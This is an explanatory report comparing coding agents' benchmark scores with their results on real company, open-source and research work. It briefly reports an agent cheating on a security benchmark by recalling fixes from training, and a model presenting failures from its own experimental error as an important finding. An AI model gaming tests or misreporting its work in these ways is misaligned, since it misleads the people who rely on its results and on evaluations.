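The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. They also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and 85% of them scored at least 80%, so much of the disagreement with the original merge decisions was about minor fixes. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still about half of their test scores. Strictness about minor fixes therefore does not explain the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results.

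METR never had two maintainers review the same patch, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. The developers who screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified did rate the same tasks independently, and they agreed only weakly. METR's control also included no human patches that the projects had rejected, so it can't show how often these reviewers would accept bad work.

This matters a great deal for the verdict on a single patch or a small difference between two agents, but less for an average over hundreds of patches, where harsh and lenient decisions partly cancel out and a control group can correct for general strictness. Tests are far more consistent, but they can repeat the same mistake every time, and they also contain their author's preferences, such as the exact warning text in SWE-bench's scikit-learn task.

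FrontierCode collects human judgement once and can then grade any number of patches. But its fixed rules reflect one maintainer's taste, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often a second maintainer would choose the same blocking criteria.

FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found cases that the original had missed. Some of those merged pull requests might score zero. Cognition could check by grading them all, which would give FrontierCode a human baseline like METR's 68%.

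### Code that works but is not secure

Judging security depends less on taste, because a test can check whether an attack succeeds. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes from features that human programmers first wrote with a security flaw and later repaired. They began with more than 20,000 such repairs and kept 186 tasks from Python projects, covering 79 types of weakness.

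For each task, they took the code from before the security repair and had an agent delete the whole feature. Another agent wrote a request for the feature without mentioning security. The agent being tested has to write the feature again, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and a second checks for the security flaw. The original human version had to pass the first set and fail the second, and the repaired version had to pass both. People also reviewed the security tests and rewrote those that would reject a different but equally safe solution.

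SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working features for 57% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. This means 79% of its working solutions were insecure. Telling agents which type of weakness to avoid helped little. According to Zhao's slides on the work, it raised the share of secure solutions by about 3 percentage points and lowered the share of working ones by up to 7.

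Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security software, has run newer agents on a 200-task version. The table includes its results from March and two from June that Hyrax (2026) reports:

| Model and harness | Works | Works and is secure | Working solutions with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent (original study) | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
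| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cursor | 73.7% | 13.4% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |

Agents have become much better at making the feature work, but the share of working solutions with the flaw has hardly changed. Francis's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark 2026* lists 24 combinations of model and harness, and the best produced secure solutions for 29.0% of the tasks. Agents do poorly in other languages too. On the 105 C and C++ tasks in *SecureVibeBench* (2026), the best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8%.

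SusVibes consists entirely of features where a human programmer had already made a security mistake, so the human programmers' first versions would score 0%. Its results show how often agents make security mistakes where people have made them before, and most everyday code has fewer such places. The benchmark therefore cannot support Endor Labs' conclusion that over 80% of code written by language models in realistic settings introduces vulnerabilities.

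Agents can also pass the security tests by copying the repair or recalling it from training. Compagna (2026), writing for Endor Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to do very well until a closer review found grading faults and two kinds of cheating. According to Hyrax, Endor Labs confirmed cheating on 38 of the 200 tasks, and in 33 of them the model had recalled the repair from training.

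## How scores compare with results at work, 2025 and 2026

Hidden tests and maintainers' reviews assess a single patch for a task that someone has already chosen and described. Employers care more about whether their software works correctly and whether the next version ships sooner. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to measuring this, some by giving agents real work from companies and others by counting what programmers produce with AI tools. The models in these studies differ widely in age, so a poor result from early 2025 is weak evidence about an agent on sale in December 2026.

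### Ten tasks from private company code

*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, September 2026) describes a benchmark built from code that businesses use and have licensed to Specific Labs. One codebase is from an event app with more than 200,000 users, and another is from a consumer finance service. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet, so an agent cannot look up the fix.

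In one task, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the service set their own rate, some need a rate for the buyer's address from an outside tax provider, and some charge nothing. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the provider rejects an address, the program must report the problem and still issue the invoice. Once the invoice is settled, the program must also file the sale with the provider. The instructions are one paragraph long, and the agent has to work out from the code how to make the change.

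Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each of ten tasks, or 640 runs in total.

| Model | Harness | Successful runs out of 80 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
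| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 13 | 16.2% |

Each task is worth 10 points, and Fable 5.1 leads third-placed Gemini 3.8 Flash by less than that. The formula for repeated attempts in the discussion of Android Bench 1.0 gives Fable 5.1's score a margin of error of 11 to 30 points either way, depending on how much its success varies between tasks. Even with 30 more points, it would score only about 69%. The results therefore support the conclusion that leading agents often fail at work like this, but they aren't enough to rank models with similar scores or to estimate how well agents do on company software in general.

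Three of these models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, score much higher on DeepSWE, between 68% and 75%. Specific Labs considers its own instructions about as explicit as DeepSWE's. If so, vague instructions cannot explain much of the gap. A more likely cause is that the models had to follow a company's own rules across several connected services, but the harnesses also differed, and these ten tasks may be harder.

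### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

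Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of the test with slightly older models. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without human help.

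In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored the models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. According to the paper, Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these results, or asked for changes, if an employee had submitted it.

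A model can lead the index and still miss this standard because the index only compares models with one another. The index and the standard also cover different kinds of work. In October, the models did worst on open-ended tasks that required judgement, which benchmarks tend to leave out because a program cannot easily grade them. For example, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

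The leading models did better on coding and data analysis, so the overall result is only weak evidence that coding benchmarks are misleading. Coding results had been worse in February, when Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) described an attempt to rebuild a website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code made a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the original's. The site would probably have passed a test that only checked whether it loaded and its controls responded.

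The score also understates progress because Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If Epoch AI keeps removing such tasks, the remaining ones will always be those that models fail, however much work it has already handed over to models.

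### Turning pass rates into lengths of work

A pass rate such as Fable 5.1's 38.8% on Real-SWE does not show how large a job an agent can handle. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure this. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}.$$

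Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k controls how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the agent may finish much sooner.

To find the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, we set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

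$$t_{80}=h\cdot 4^{-1/k}.$$

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and about 25 minutes for 80%. These figures imply a slope, k, of about 0.8 for the curve relating success to task length. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, GPT-5 would be 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than four minutes. The horizons are so far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent still fails some fairly short tasks. For someone who will use the work without checking it, the 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% one, and may still be too long.

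Later models have much longer horizons, but METR's tasks are no longer long enough to measure them precisely. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours at 50% success, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours.

A horizon also depends on the type of work and how it is graded. Epoch AI notes that METR's horizons for computer tasks that require reading a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than its main figures, though they grow about as fast. An Android agent needs this skill if it tests its own app by tapping through it on an emulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was far shorter when maintainers judged its patches than when they were graded by tests.

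### Pull requests to Android and iPhone apps

Researchers have also studied what happens to the code that agents submit to real projects. In *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS Development*, Khan, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 2,901 pull requests written by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude between May and November 2025. The 98 Android and 95 iPhone (iOS) projects all came from AIDev, a large dataset of agents' pull requests. AIDev also supplied the 1,078 pull requests from May to July, and the researchers found the other 1,823 by searching GitHub.

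The Android projects accepted 71.0% of the pull requests, and the iOS projects accepted 63.7%. These rates may cover only the pull requests from May to July, because Khan and colleagues say they added the later ones to study how long merging took. On Android, the acceptance rate was 76.8% for Codex, 42.3% for Cursor and 28.0% for Copilot. On iOS, the agents' rates ranged from 51% to 79%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

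On Android, acceptance also varied with the kind of change. Maintainers accepted all the translations, 88% of user interface changes and 75% of bug fixes. They accepted smaller shares of new features, build changes and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The paper's abstract lists new features among the most accepted kinds, but its detailed results put them among the least. Refactoring resembles the migrations in Android Bench 2.0, where the leading agents passed 30% of their attempts. On iOS, the kind of change made no significant difference to acceptance.

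These acceptance rates are much higher than the 3% to 4% that leading models scored on MobileDev-Bench when they had to find the relevant files. Such a gap can arise even if the benchmark is fair, because every model on a benchmark gets the same tasks, while people at work can avoid giving an agent tasks they expect it to do badly. The person who instructs the agent may also merge the result, possibly after correcting it.

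Pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. Khan and colleagues looked at ten rejected pull requests and found causes such as usage limits, a lack of feedback from reviewers, and automatic closure after inactivity. An accepted pull request may still contain a bug, since no hidden tests check it.

Acceptance rates are a particularly unreliable way to compare agents because people use the agents for different work. The 2026 paper *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* covers 33,596 pull requests from AIDev's more popular projects, not only mobile ones. In that sample, Codex wrote more than twice as many new features as bug fixes, while Copilot wrote more fixes than features. Copilot's failures were also more likely to appear in the data. In 2025, its agent opened a draft pull request when it started work, while a Codex user could inspect the finished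 code first and discard it without leaving a public trace.

### What programmers produce with AI

Counting pull requests also does not show whether an agent saved anyone time. Measuring that requires comparing programmers' work with and without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, however, experienced programmers working in large open-source projects they knew well took longer with AI.

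METR had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. Programmers' own impressions are therefore poor evidence of how useful an agent is.

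METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new participants took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). In February 2026, METR warned that these estimates were unreliable because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

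A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code with no limit on spending. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out during the study period.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. After comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The exact effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company was also unusually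 well prepared, and He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The additional pull requests were larger and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, even though a target for pull requests encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The shares of changes that the company later reversed or had to fix stayed about the same.

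However, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The steady rate of reversals is encouraging, but it would not reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied several generations of coding tools and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra work may have gone into larger releases, since a release can contain any number of changes. But if people wanted the extra software, downloads should eventually increase too.

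### Where scores and results agree

Over long periods, models with higher scores do better at real work. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare agents' freelance projects with a professional's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. It also reports later results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These three models rank in the same order on coding benchmarks. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, even after Cursor blocked access to the answers. But the index includes much non-programming work, such as architecture and video, and the newer models had better harnesses.

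Software engineering benchmarks seem to predict results on company code better than general rankings do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. Fable 5.1 also came first on Real-SWE, though by only four runs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) similarly ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields, from law to chip design, but calls it bad at software engineering.

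Two models can rank in one order on a general index and the opposite order on Real-SWE. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on Epoch AI's general index, while Mantell and Stewart give Gemini 3.8 Flash 157. On Real-SWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in almost twice as many runs as GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is 12 runs, which could come from two tasks, so it's too early to conclude that the index score is inaccurate for either model.

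The developers in He and colleagues' study did not clearly benefit more from AI after any of the three Claude releases. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because the company's logs do not record which model each developer used. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose fastest after Opus 4.5 came out, and eventually reached about 90%. Developers may have given agents more of their work because the model was better.

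### What might explain the gap

One possible explanation is that agents lack context, the knowledge of a project or company that experienced employees have. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the gains came mostly from repositories created since 2022, and older ones hardly benefited. METR's first trial found a slowdown in mature projects, whose programmers already knew the code well. Both findings fit this explanation, but old code also differs from new code in other ways. Epoch AI gave its models about as much context as a new employee gets, and they still fell short, so providing more documents may not be enough.

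Some experimental evidence supports *unclear goals* as an explanation. GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by about two thirds without the detailed requirements, though false failures probably explain part of the drop. The Epoch AI results also support this explanation, because the leading models did worse on open-ended tasks. But those tasks may also need skills that the models lack and that clearer instructions would not supply.

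*Review* could also limit the benefit if agents write code faster than people can check it. The doubled load on reviewers supports this, as does *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. For contributors it calls fleet operators, whose work shows strong signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. For AI-written pull requests in general, the rate was typically 8.1 points lower than for other pull requests, but this gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor.

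These figures suggest that many teams respond to the extra code by checking less of it themselves. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated tools took over much of the checking, so review did not stop output from doubling. A shortage of reviewers may therefore make review less careful long before it reduces the number of merged changes.
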